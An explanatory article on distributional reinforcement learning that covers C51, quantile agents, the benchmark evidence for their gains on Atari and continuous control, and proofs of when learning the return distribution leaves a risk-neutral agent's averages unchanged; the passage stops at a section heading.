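# Why learning the distribution of returns improves average performance in reinforcement learning

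## Returns, value functions and agents that learn distributions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many agents estimate the average total reward that will follow each available action, then take the action with the highest estimate. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent estimates the probability of each possible total, so it can distinguish a certain total of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10. In the standard form, it then uses these probabilities to calculate the average for each action and still picks the action with the highest average.

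The agent that learns the distribution tends to score higher on average, even though both agents rank actions by expected return. The best-known early example is C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They built it mainly by changing the output and training loss of an existing agent, DQN, and it outscored DQN on 50 of 57 Atari games. They were surprised that learning the distribution made any difference to a policy aimed only at expected return.

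### Returns, values and bootstrapping

At each step the agent observes a state x (in a video game, the last few screen images), takes an action a, and receives a reward r and a next state x′. It picks actions using a policy, π, which may involve chance. The usual formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the reward and next state. This is a simplification, because the world has its own hidden state, and the agent can treat its state and the world's as the same only if its observations reveal that hidden state (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

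The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given point onward:

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The return is random because rewards, transitions and the agent's choices can vary from one run to the next. Its expectation is the value. The Q-value, Q(x,a) = E[Z(x,a)], is the expected return from taking action a in state x and following the policy afterwards.

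The critic is the part of an agent that makes these predictions. A scalar critic predicts one number for each action, the expected return, while a distributional critic predicts the return's probability distribution. Both agents in the puzzle are risk-neutral, meaning they judge actions by expected return alone.

An agent could learn Q-values by playing to the end of many games and averaging the returns, but this is slow. The Bellman equation offers a shortcut by tying each value to the values one step later:

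Q(x,a) = E[R] + γE[Q(X′,A′)]

Capital letters mark random quantities, here the reward, the next state and the next action. DeepMind's *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning* illustrates the equation with a commuter whose train journey has three legs of 5 minutes each. One day in five, the train breaks down and the journey takes 15 minutes longer, so the average journey takes 18 minutes. The prediction is 13 minutes at the second station and, if the train has not broken down yet, 8 minutes at the third. Each prediction equals the time of the next leg plus the prediction at the following station.

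An agent trained on this relation moves each prediction toward a target that contains another of its own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. Q-learning, the method behind all the agents in this section, uses the target r + γ max Q(x′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Errors in the critic's predictions therefore carry over into the targets, and the targets change as the critic learns.

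### DQN

In a small problem the Q-values fit in a table. Atari screens have far too many possible states for that, so DQN, the deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, computes them with a neural network: screen images go in and one Q-value per action comes out. For each observed transition (x, a, r, x′), training reduces the squared error

[r + γ max Q(x′,a′) − Q(x,a)]²

While it learns, the agent follows an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value.

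Bootstrapping with a neural network is unstable, so DQN adds a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past transitions, and the agent trains on random samples from it so that nearly identical consecutive frames don't dominate an update. The target network is a copy of the critic that is updated only periodically, and it supplies the prediction used in the target. Without it, every update would also change the target. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents both devices as ideas for stabilization and treats DQN as a training system as well as a network architecture. The distributional agents below keep nearly all of that system, so comparisons with DQN are informative.

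### The distributional Bellman equation

The return itself obeys an equation of the same shape, without the expectations:

Z(x,a) =ᴰ R + γZ(X′,A′)

The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, though they need not match on any particular run. For the commuter, the distribution at the first station has two journey times, 15 minutes with probability 0.8 and 30 with probability 0.2. At the next station, before any breakdown, the two possibilities are 10 and 25, and at the last they are 5 and 20. A scalar critic at the first station would learn only the average of 18 minutes, which never occurs on any day. Taking the expectation of both sides of the equation gives the ordinary Bellman equation, so an agent that solved the distributional version exactly would learn the same Q-values.

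Bellemare and his co-authors proved that, for a fixed policy, each application of the equation shrinks the distance between any two candidate sets of return distributions to at most γ times its previous value. They measured distance with the Wasserstein metric, which reflects how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Repeated application therefore converges on the true distributions.

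When the agent improves its policy as it learns, the averages still converge exponentially fast to the optimal Q-values, but the distributions may never converge. For example, a state might have one action that always gives a reward of 0 and another that gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both actions have the same average return, so the slightest change in the estimates can flip the agent's choice. The distribution that the preceding state should predict then switches between a single spike at 0 and a pair of spikes at 1 and −1. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) gives the full theory.

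### C51

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, and it usually cannot average over every possible next state. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) lists four approximations that turn the distributional Bellman equation into a working algorithm: a restricted family of distributions, sampled transitions, a projection back into the family, and gradient steps on a loss.

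C51 restricts its distributions to 51 fixed return values, the atoms, which run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. For each action the network outputs 51 scores, and the softmax function converts the scores θᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

These are positive and sum to one. The Q-value is the average Σ zᵢpᵢ, where zᵢ is the return that atom i stands for.

Given a transition (x, a, r, x′), the agent computes the mean of the predicted return distribution for every action in x′ and selects the action with the highest mean. It then takes the target network's predicted distribution for that action and moves each atom from zⱼ to r + γzⱼ. Multiplying by γ shrinks the distribution toward zero, and adding r shifts it. The moved atoms almost never land on the original grid, so a projection step splits each atom's probability between its two neighbours on the grid, giving more to the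 nearer one. If an atom lands at y, between zᵢ and zᵢ₊₁, the lower neighbour gets the share (zᵢ₊₁ − y)/(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) and the upper one gets the rest. Probability that lands beyond either end of the grid goes to the atom at that end.

A grid of three atoms, at 0, 1 and 2, illustrates this. The reward is 0, γ = 0.9, and the next state's distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of 0 and 2.

| Next-state return | Probability | Moved to | Given to atom 0 | Given to atom 1 | Given to atom 2 |
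|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Target | | | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The point at 1.8 lies four fifths of the way from 1 to 2, so atom 2 receives four fifths of that point's probability. The target's mean is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.9, the same value a scalar critic would compute as 0 + 0.9 × 1. However, the projection increases the variance from 0.81 to 0.89.

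Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this projection preserves the mean if the moved distribution stays within the range of the atoms. Outside that range, the mean can change. If the reward in the example were 1, the moved atoms would be at 1 and 2.8, the projection would move the second back to 2, and the target's mean would be 1.5 instead of the correct 1.9.

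The last step compares the network's prediction p with the target m through the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification:

−Σ mᵢ log pᵢ

This is smallest when p equals m. Its gradient with respect to score i is pᵢ − mᵢ, so training raises the score of any atom with too little probability and lowers the score of any atom with too much. Suppose the network currently predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the three atoms. The mean of that prediction already matches the target mean of 0.9, so a scalar critic would have no error and learn nothing from the transition. C51 computes errors of −0.2, 0.4 and −0.2 and adjusts all three scores. A small gradient step on those scores temporarily moves the predicted mean slightly below 0.9.

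C51 chooses actions by reducing each return distribution to its average and following an ε-greedy policy on the averages. Bellemare and his co-authors left other uses of the distribution to future work. Rowland and colleagues showed that, for a fixed policy, the projected updates converge to their own fixed point, and that adding atoms brings this point arbitrarily close to the true return distributions. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) builds on that result.

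### Quantile methods: QR-DQN and IQN

C51 learns probabilities for a fixed set of returns. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an agent that instead represents a distribution by N learned return values, each with fixed probability 1/N. These values estimate the quantiles at the evenly spaced levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N), ..., (2N − 1)/(2N). The quantile at level τ is the return below which a fraction τ of outcomes falls.

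To learn a quantile from samples, the agent uses the quantile regression loss. Let u be a sampled return minus the current estimate. The loss is

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)u if u < 0

The loss is τ per unit of error when the estimate is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, the penalty per unit is nine times as large for guessing too low as for guessing too high, so the upward and downward adjustments balance when only a tenth of the samples lie above the estimate, which is then the 0.9 quantile. At τ = 0.5 the two penalties are equal and the estimate is the median.

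In QR-DQN the samples are bootstrapped, as in C51. The agent chooses the next action with the highest mean, which is the average of that action's N locations, and moves each location θⱼ to r + γθⱼ. It then applies the loss to every pair of current and moved locations. Since the locations can go anywhere, the method needs no grid, preset range or projection. In the three-atom example, two locations at 0 and 2 would move to 0 and 1.8, which keeps the correct mean of 0.9 and variance of 0.81. For Atari the designers used 200 locations. They suspected that the sharp corner at zero in the plain quantile loss would hamper a neural network, so they also tested a version with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold and linear beyond it.

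In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) removed the fixed list of levels. Their agent, IQN, takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile, so one network represents the entire quantile function. The network encodes τ through a set of cosine functions and multiplies the result, element by element, with the features extracted from the screen. In each update, the agent draws some values of τ at random for the current state and others for the next state, then sums the quantile Huber loss over all the pairs. In their tests, eight draws for each state captured most of the long-run benefit. To choose an action, the standard version estimates each action's mean return by averaging the quantiles at 32 random levels.

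### Risk, and what the distribution leaves out

A learned distribution also makes it possible to choose actions by something other than the mean. The most common alternative here is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over the worst stated fraction η of outcomes. In terms of quantiles,

CVaR(η) = (1/η) × the integral of the quantile function from 0 to η

If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its mean is 1 and its CVaR at η = 0.5 is 0, because the worse half of the outcomes are all 0. At η = 1, CVaR equals the mean. To maximize CVaR, IQN only has to change how it draws τ when comparing actions, sampling between 0 and η instead of between 0 and 1 as in the risk-neutral version. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that, given the quantile function, choosing a risk measure means choosing which quantiles to average and how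 to weight them.

The return distribution describes only the randomness of outcomes, which remains however much data the agent collects. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues call this intrinsic uncertainty, as distinct from parametric uncertainty, which is the agent's ignorance. The methods above aim to capture only intrinsic uncertainty. An agent that has bet on a fair coin ten thousand times has nothing left to learn about the coin, but its return distribution should still be wide. If the agent took that width as a sign of ignorance, it would keep returning to the coin. A lever that always pays 5 has a return distribution with no spread, even if the agent has never pulled it and doesn't know what it pays.

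The source of the spread can be hard to identify. C51 learned broad distributions on Atari games even though the emulator that Bellemare and his co-authors used is deterministic. They attributed the apparent randomness to the agent's limited view of the game, its changing policy and its approximation errors.

### The reasons offered in 2017

Bellemare and his co-authors argued that learning distributions "matters in the presence of approximation", when a network must generalize across states because it cannot store each one separately. They offered five conjectures about why it improves performance.

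One possible explanation is reduced chattering. When a greedy agent's estimates are approximate, its policy can keep switching between actions without converging. The target distribution can change sharply with each switch, as in the tie between a certain 0 and a gamble on 1 or −1. "A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" suggests that gradient steps on the categorical loss blend the successive targets, so the agent in effect averages over the policies it is switching between.

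State aliasing, in which different game situations look identical to the agent, is a related problem. In Pong, the exact moment a point is scored depends on internal registers that the screen does not show, and C51 learned a distribution with two peaks, one for each possible timing. On this account, a critic that represents both outcomes has a steadier target than one that predicts a single number between them. In Space Invaders, actions that fired the laser too early led to a lost game. C51's distributions for those actions likewise put substantial probability on a return of 0, separate from the high returns that come with survival.

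"A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" also gives richer predictions as a possible reason for the improvement. C51 predicts 51 probabilities for each action, while DQN predicts a single expected return. Earlier work had found that extra prediction tasks help a network learn. Most such tasks are only loosely related to the score, but C51's predictions are about the return itself, so their accuracy directly affects how well the agent plays.

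Inductive bias, the set of assumptions a method builds in before it sees any data, was another possible explanation for the gain. C51's grid treats all returns above 10 as equivalent, and all returns below −10 as equivalent, which changes the learning problem. But clipping DQN's values in a similar way lowered its performance in most games, so a bounded range cannot account for the gain by itself.

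The last explanation suggested in "A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced C51, is well-behaved optimization. Cross-entropy between categorical distributions is a fairly easy loss to minimize, and this alone might explain some of the improvement. A later loss, HL-Gauss, made this testable by using cross-entropy without modelling the return distribution. However, early trials with a related loss on continuous densities had not worked well, and the paper predicted that a closer fit to the Wasserstein metric would beat C51. QR-DQN later took up this idea.

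## How much distributional critics raise average returns

Most of the evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. Raw scores differ by orders of magnitude from game to game, so researchers rescale each one against a human tester and an agent that acts at random:

human-normalized score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent that matches the human tester scores 100%. Researchers then summarize an agent by its mean or median over all the games.

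### C51 against DQN

Bellemare and colleagues tested C51 on 57 games, five of which they had used to choose its settings. The table combines their results with Dabney and colleagues' later results for QR-DQN.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human | Games above DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228% | 79% | 24 | n/a |
| Double DQN | 307% | 118% | 33 | 43 |
| DQN with prioritized replay | 434% | 124% | 39 | 48 |
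| Dueling DQN with prioritized replay | 592% | 172% | 39 | 44 |
| C51 | 701% | 178% | 40 | 50 |
| QR-DQN | 915% | 211% | 41 | 54 |

The agents in the middle rows have scalar critics but add other improvements. Double DQN corrects a tendency to overestimate values, prioritized replay trains more often on transitions with large errors, and a dueling network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. C51 had none of these improvements, yet its median was slightly above that of an agent with two of them. It did particularly well on Seaquest and on some games where rewards are rare, such as Venture and Private Eye.

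The scores in the table are the best results from runs of 200 million frames, during which Bellemare and colleagues paused training every million frames to evaluate the agent. This favours agents whose performance varies widely, because one lucky evaluation can set the score. The researchers therefore also compared performance during training, averaged over three random seeds (independent runs that differ only in their random numbers). Within 50 million frames, C51 had overtaken a fully trained DQN on 45 of the 57 games. C51 processed frames at about 75% of DQN's speed, so its 50 million frames took about a third of the time DQN needed for 200 million.

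"A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning" also varied the number of atoms (possible returns) on the five tuning games. Too few atoms gave poor results, and adding more always helped, up to the 51 used in C51, which beat DQN in all five games. A simpler version, the Bernoulli algorithm, had two possible returns and one learned probability per action. The probability and the mean return determine each other, so this critic carries no more information than a scalar one. It still beat DQN in three of the five games, which suggests that some of C51's gain came from the change of loss.

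Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could do well by memorizing a sequence of button presses. A later version of the environment guards against this with "sticky actions", which ignore the agent's action on each frame with probability 0.25. C51 kept its advantage over DQN with sticky actions. Its mean improvement was 126% and its median improvement was 21.5%, on a scale set by the scores of a random agent and DQN. The typical gain was therefore modest, and a minority of games with very large gains pulled up the mean.

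### How far the mean depends on a few games

The published version of the C51 paper gave a mean of 1010%, which an erratum lowered to 701% because of a single game, Atlantis. Evaluation episodes normally stop after 30 minutes of play, but some of C51's Atlantis episodes had run longer. Enforcing the limit lowered C51's Atlantis score from 3.7 million to 841,075, or from 22,824% of the human baseline to 5,199%. Averaged over 57 games, that drop accounts for the entire 309-percentage-point correction. The median stayed at 178%.

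Even after the correction, Atlantis contributes 91 of the 701 percentage points in C51's mean, and the mean over the other 56 games is about 621%. C51 beat DQN in most games, but a ratio such as "three times DQN's mean" is a poor measure of its advantage in a typical game.

The median has the opposite weakness, because an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. Atlantis would fall in the discarded top quarter. They also recommended reporting confidence intervals, computed by resampling the runs. In their case study of a benchmark that gives agents only 100,000 steps per game, conclusions drawn from single summary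 numbers often differed from those the intervals supported. The headline scores for C51 and DQN each came from one run per game, which is too few to estimate such an interval.

### Quantile agents

QR-DQN raised the mean to 915% and the median to 211% with the Huber version of its quantile loss. With the plain quantile loss, it reached 881% and 199%, so most of the improvement over C51 did not depend on smoothing the loss. The Huber version's median was 33 percentage points higher than C51's, a relative increase of about 19%, though Dabney and colleagues described it as a 33% increase.

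Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues reported still higher scores for IQN, with a mean of 1019% and a median of 218% over five seeds, compared with 864% and 193% for QR-DQN over three seeds. QR-DQN's median was 18 points lower than originally reported, although the algorithm had not changed. That drop is more than half of QR-DQN's original lead over C51. Differences of this size between distributional agents are hard to interpret, but the gap between any of them and the original DQN is much larger.

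The improvement did not extend to every game. Dabney and colleagues found that after 200 million frames, every agent they compared still scored less than 10% of the human score on a tenth of the games.

### How the Adam optimizer narrowed the gap

These comparisons changed more than the critic's output. QR-DQN differs from DQN in its output layer, its loss and its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The original DQN used RMSProp, while QR-DQN and C51 used Adam.

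RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. Adam does the same, but also averages the gradient itself over recent steps:

change in weight = −α m / (√v + ε)

Here m is the running average of the gradient, v is the running average of its square, α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, unrelated to the ε of ε-greedy exploration. Adam also corrects m and v for starting at zero. Averaging the gradient smooths out noise from small batches and shifting bootstrapped targets. If ε is much larger than √v, weights with small gradients hardly move, while a small ε makes the size of a step nearly independent of the gradient's scale.

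Bellemare and colleagues also tuned their distributional agent, trying several values of ε and of the return range on five games. Dabney and colleagues tuned theirs by searching over 60 combinations of five learning rates, three values of ε and four numbers of quantiles. The DQN scores in the table come from an agent with older settings.

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) measured the effect of the optimizer in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded the experience of a DQN agent on 60 Atari games and trained other agents on those recordings alone. Since every agent learned from the same data, none could gain by exploring better. They set 100% at the score of the original DQN, which had learned by playing the games. The median score was 83.4% for offline DQN with RMSProp, 111.9% for offline DQN with Adam, and 118.9% for offline QR-DQN with Adam. The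 change of optimizer accounts for about 28 of the 35 points between offline DQN with RMSProp and offline QR-DQN, leaving 7 for the quantile critic and its loss.

That split applies to offline training and may not hold when agents collect their own data, but the standard DQN baseline was weak there too. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) trained DQN with Adam and with RMSProp, using both squared error and Huber loss with each. Adam with squared error did best overall, ahead of the usual RMSProp with Huber loss. Comparisons with the original DQN therefore overstate the benefit of learning the distribution, because they include gains that a scalar agent can get from a better optimizer.

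The size of the network is a smaller concern. In games with all 18 actions, C51's 51 outputs per action add about 460,000 weights to a network of about 1.7 million. The extra weights are all in the last layer, so the layers that process the screen stay the same size.

### Removing the distribution from Rainbow

An ablation, which removes one component from a working agent and retrains the agent without it, avoids some of these problems. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) ran ablations on Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to DQN: double Q-learning, prioritized replay, dueling networks, multi-step targets, learned noise for exploration and C51's distributional critic. The full agent had a median score of 223% on the 57 games.

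Removing prioritized replay or multi-step targets from Rainbow reduced performance the most, followed by removing the distributional critic. The version with a scalar critic matched full Rainbow for about the first 40 million frames, then fell behind, mostly on games where the agents were already near or above human level.

This comparison is cleaner than comparing C51 with DQN because the optimizer, replay method and exploration method stay the same. However, removing the distribution also changes the loss. The comparison may also overstate the benefit somewhat, since the researchers tuned the settings for the full agent and did not retune them after each removal.

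Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated these experiments on problems small enough to run many times. They used four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and five simplified Atari games from a suite called MinAtar. They added each component to DQN and also removed each one from Rainbow. As on full Atari, combining all the components gave the best agent overall, but the distributional critic's benefit did not carry over to every task. Adding it alone to DQN lowered performance on some tasks, such as Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and the MinAtar version of Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow raised performance on some tasks, such as MountainCar and the MinAtar version of Seaquest.

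### Continuous control

In robotics tasks, an action is a list of continuous values, such as the torque at each joint, so the agent cannot compare every action as DQN does. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the actor, to output actions for which the critic predicts a high average return. The critic still affects the agent's behavior only through this average, but the actor's training also depends on how the average changes with the action.

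Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) brought a critic like C51's to this setting with D4PG, in *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients*. D4PG also uses many parallel actors to collect data, multi-step targets and, in some versions, prioritized replay. Based on ablations, they attributed part of the gain to the distributional critic, but the full agent's scores reflect all these changes.

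Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a common scalar baseline. It rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its actions, and it trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to limit overestimation. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, Duan, Guan and colleagues (2022) replaced the scalar critics with one that predicts a normal distribution of returns, and reported state-of-the-art results on simulated robots.

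A later comparison had the opposite result. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained SAC actors with several critics on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the average return, with the change from scalar SAC in brackets. DSAC's critic represents the return as a normal distribution.

| Task | Scalar SAC | IQN critic | DSAC |
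|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,122 | 3,487 (−43%) | 2,013 (−67%) |
| HalfCheetah | 12,776 | 10,930 (−14%) | 12,974 (+2%) |
| Hopper | 3,631 | 3,302 (−9%) | 3,523 (−3%) |
| Humanoid | 5,207 | 4,729 (−9%) | 3,443 (−34%) |
| Walker2d | 4,854 | 4,767 (−2%) | 3,297 (−32%) |

The IQN critic did worse than the scalar one on all five tasks, and DSAC did worse on four. Some of these differences, such as IQN's 2% deficit on Walker2d, are well within the variation between runs, but the losses on Ant are large. Ding and colleagues used only three seeds and averaged each seed's best result. They also reimplemented the baselines in their own code, where a method may do worse than in its original implementation. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that any distributional critic will improve any agent.

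Two other distributional critics, truncated quantile critics and Ding and colleagues' diffusion-based critic, beat scalar SAC on all five tasks. Truncated quantile critics beat it by 1% to 20%. Both methods discard their highest return predictions to counter overestimation, so learning the distribution may not be the only reason they do better.

### Recent agents with distributional critics

Categorical critics have since become common in continuous control. FastTD3, which Seo and colleagues introduced in 2025 to train simulated humanoids quickly, combines one with parallel simulation and very large training batches. BRC, which Nauman and colleagues introduced the same year, combines one with a much larger, regularized network. The success of these agents shows that categorical critics work well in strong systems, but not how much the critics contribute.

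*FLAG* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolates the critic's effect better. Its agent pairs a distributional critic with an actor that turns random noise into actions through a learned flow. An ablation replaced that critic with a scalar one on Dog-run, where a simulated dog with many joints must learn to run. On a scale where 1 is the maximum return, the distributional version scored 0.680 and the scalar version 0.576 over five seeds. The gain is 18%, but the intervals overlap slightly (0.646 to 0.768 for the distributional critic and 0.440 to 0.673 for the scalar one).

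This is among the cleaner tests available because the actor and the rest of the training procedure stay the same. But it covers only Dog-run, the hardest of the four dog tasks in the paper. On Dog-stand, the full agent already scored 0.974, so any critic could improve the result only slightly.

The effect is large compared with the usual gaps between competing agents. On Dog-run, FLAG beat the next-best agent, DIME, by 0.051, about half the difference made by switching FLAG's critic. An agent with a distributional critic could therefore appear better than an older one only because of its critic. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues gave the competing agents distributional critics too, except for one whose critic already predicted a mean and a standard deviation.

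Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. In *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics*, they started from Flow Q-learning, which has a scalar critic, and kept its actor and actor settings. Their main proposal adds a flow-matching critic, but they also tested a simpler version with only a distributional critic. They described the simpler version's improvement over the scalar agent as marginal and limited to certain cases.

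On the 50 OGBench tasks in which the agent observes positions and velocities directly, the average success rate rises from 43.6% with the scalar critic to 49.5% with the distributional one. The distributional critic scored higher on 41 tasks, the same on seven and lower on two. Many of the individual differences are small compared with the variation over the eight seeds, but they favor the distributional critic so consistently that chance is unlikely to explain the overall gain. The complete proposed method reached 53.4%, so the simpler distributional critic accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

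The gain varied by type of task. Average success rose from 29% to 39% for a robot arm moving two cubes, from 60% to 69% for a four-legged robot playing football, and only from 4% to 6% in the large humanoid maze. On five tasks where the agent sees only images, average success fell from 65% to 63% (four seeds).

Chen and colleagues then let the agents continue learning by acting in the environment. The average gap on the 50 tasks shrank from 5.9 to 3.9 percentage points, and about two thirds of the remaining gap came from tasks on which the scalar agent finished with no successes. The distributional critic seems to have helped mainly by preventing complete failures. As in the other ablations, the distributional critic also used a different loss, in this case the quantile Huber loss.

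Randomness in the environment may also affect the size of the gain. In *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) compared scalar and distributional agents on six MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each. Their agent predicts a distribution over both the return and its gradient with respect to the action. Without added noise, it only matched the scalar baselines. They then tested two kinds of noise. One multiplied everything the agent observed by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, fixed for each episode, and the other disturbed the robot's positions and velocities. Under each kind, their agent outperformed all its competitors on three of the six tasks. Because it also learns gradients and a model of the environment, the result cannot be credited to the return distribution alone.

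## When learning the distribution changes nothing

Most of the comparisons above changed the training loss along with the prediction, so they cannot show what the distribution contributes by itself. Lyle and colleagues addressed this question mainly by proving when a distributional learner and a scalar learner with the same experience must reach the same estimates of the average return. For a standard update on fixed atoms, the estimates match in every problem small enough to store in a table and in many problems with linear approximation. In those cases the distribution cannot help a risk-neutral agent, which would compute the same averages and choose the same actions without it.

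### Two learners, one stream of experience

Two agents in the same environment normally end up learning from different data, because one happens to try an action that the other does not. Lyle and colleagues removed this difference with coupling, a technique from probability theory that makes two random processes share one source of randomness. At every step, both learners receive the same transition (x, a, r, x′, a′), where a′ is the next action. The scalar learner uses it to update its values Q, and the distributional learner to update its return distributions Z.

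Suppose the learners start with the same averages:

E[Z(x,a)] = Q(x,a) for every state x and action a

Suppose one learner estimates the distribution of returns and another estimates only the expected return, and the mean of the first learner's distribution starts equal to the second learner's estimate for every state and action. Lyle and colleagues call the two update rules expectation-equivalent if these values stay equal after any number of updates, on any sequence of transitions given to both learners.

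Expectation-equivalent learners have the same averages after every update of every run. This is a stricter standard than requiring the exact solutions of the two Bellman equations to have the same averages, because one learner could still reach those averages sooner or with less noise.

### The proof for tables

In the tabular case, each state and action has its own entry, and an update changes only one entry. The scalar learner uses SARSA, which resembles Q-learning except that its target contains the value of the next action a′ instead of the maximum over actions:

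Q(x,a) ← (1 − α)Q(x,a) + α[r + γQ(x′,a′)]

Here α is the step size. The distributional learner stores a list of probabilities P(x,a) on fixed atoms. It computes a projected target, P̂, from the distribution for (x′,a′), as C51 does, and blends it into the old entry:

P(x,a) ← (1 − α)P(x,a) + αP̂

C51 would take a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss at this point, and the proof does not cover that step.

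The proof is by induction. Assume that the averages agree before an update. Shrinking the next distribution by γ and shifting it by r does the same to its mean, so the target has mean r + γQ(x′,a′) before the projection. The projection splits the probability at a point y between the neighbouring atoms zᵢ and zᵢ₊₁, and the mean of the two shares is

[(zᵢ₊₁ − y)zᵢ + (y − zᵢ)zᵢ₊₁] / (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) = y

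The projected target therefore keeps the mean r + γQ(x′,a′). The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' means, so the new entry has mean (1 − α)Q(x,a) + α[r + γQ(x′,a′)], which is the value the scalar learner computes. Neither learner changes its other entries. Since the distributional learner's means equal the scalar learner's values at the start, by induction they remain equal after every update.

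The three-atom example from the description of C51 shows one such update. Its target puts probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on returns of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the current prediction puts probability 0.5 on each of 0 and 2, and the step size is 0.1.

| | Return 0 | Return 1 | Return 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prediction | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After the update | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

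The scalar learner starts at 1, has a target of 0.9, and moves to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The distributional learner now also predicts a 1% chance of a return of 1, but this doesn't change its average.

The proof depends on the projection. Rowland and colleagues noted in 2018 that they could not give the same guarantee for a projection that moves each point to its nearest atom. In the example, this projection would round 1.8 up to 2 and give a target with mean 1. The scalar learner would lower its estimate, while the distributional learner would leave its own unchanged.

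The atoms must also cover every attainable return. If rewards lie between −R and R, a grid from −R/(1 − γ) to R/(1 − γ) is wide enough, because no shifted atom can leave it. With rewards between −1 and 1, C51's grid from −10 to 10 meets this condition only if γ is at most 0.9. Atari agents commonly use γ = 0.99, which would require a grid from −100 to 100, so C51 can get the mean wrong in games with high returns.

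Two atoms at the ends of the range are enough to learn the average, and adding more does not change it. Learning an accurate distribution takes many more atoms. In *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) derived guarantees for the blending update with rewards between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9, where returns run from 0 to 10, their condition for learning every distribution to within a Wasserstein distance of 1 requires about 4,000 atoms. With a grid that fine, the number of updates needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³), up to logarithmic factors. Scalar learning has the same rate, and they proved that no method can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Learning the full distribution therefore takes about as much experience as learning the average, but it does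 not benefit a risk-neutral agent that stores its estimates in a table.

### Which explanations the proof rules out

Expectation-equivalent learners have the same estimates of the average return on every run, so their estimates also have the same variance across runs. One popular explanation for the benefit of distributional learning, that it gives less noisy estimates of the average, therefore doesn't apply to these learners.

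A greedy agent chooses actions using only their average returns, so two agents with the same averages make the same choices. In this case, learning the distribution doesn't help an agent identify the best action, which was another proposed explanation for the improvement. Rowland and colleagues had already noted, in a step of their convergence proof, that the averages in the distributional version of Q-learning follow ordinary Q-learning exactly. Even without a shared stream of data, two such agents will take the same actions and see the same transitions if they start with the same averages and use the same random numbers for exploration and for the environment.

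The result also applies to two of the 2017 conjectures by Bellemare and colleagues, that approximating the full distribution "mitigates the effects of learning from a nonstationary policy" and that it helps when different situations look identical to the agent. The induction makes no assumption about where the transitions come from, so the policy may change constantly and the observations may hide part of the state. In the Pong example, a tabular scalar learner's estimate would still equal the mean of the distributional learner's two peaks after every update. If distributions do help with changing policies or hidden states, the help must come from some other part of the agent, such as its neural network or its loss.

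### Linear approximation

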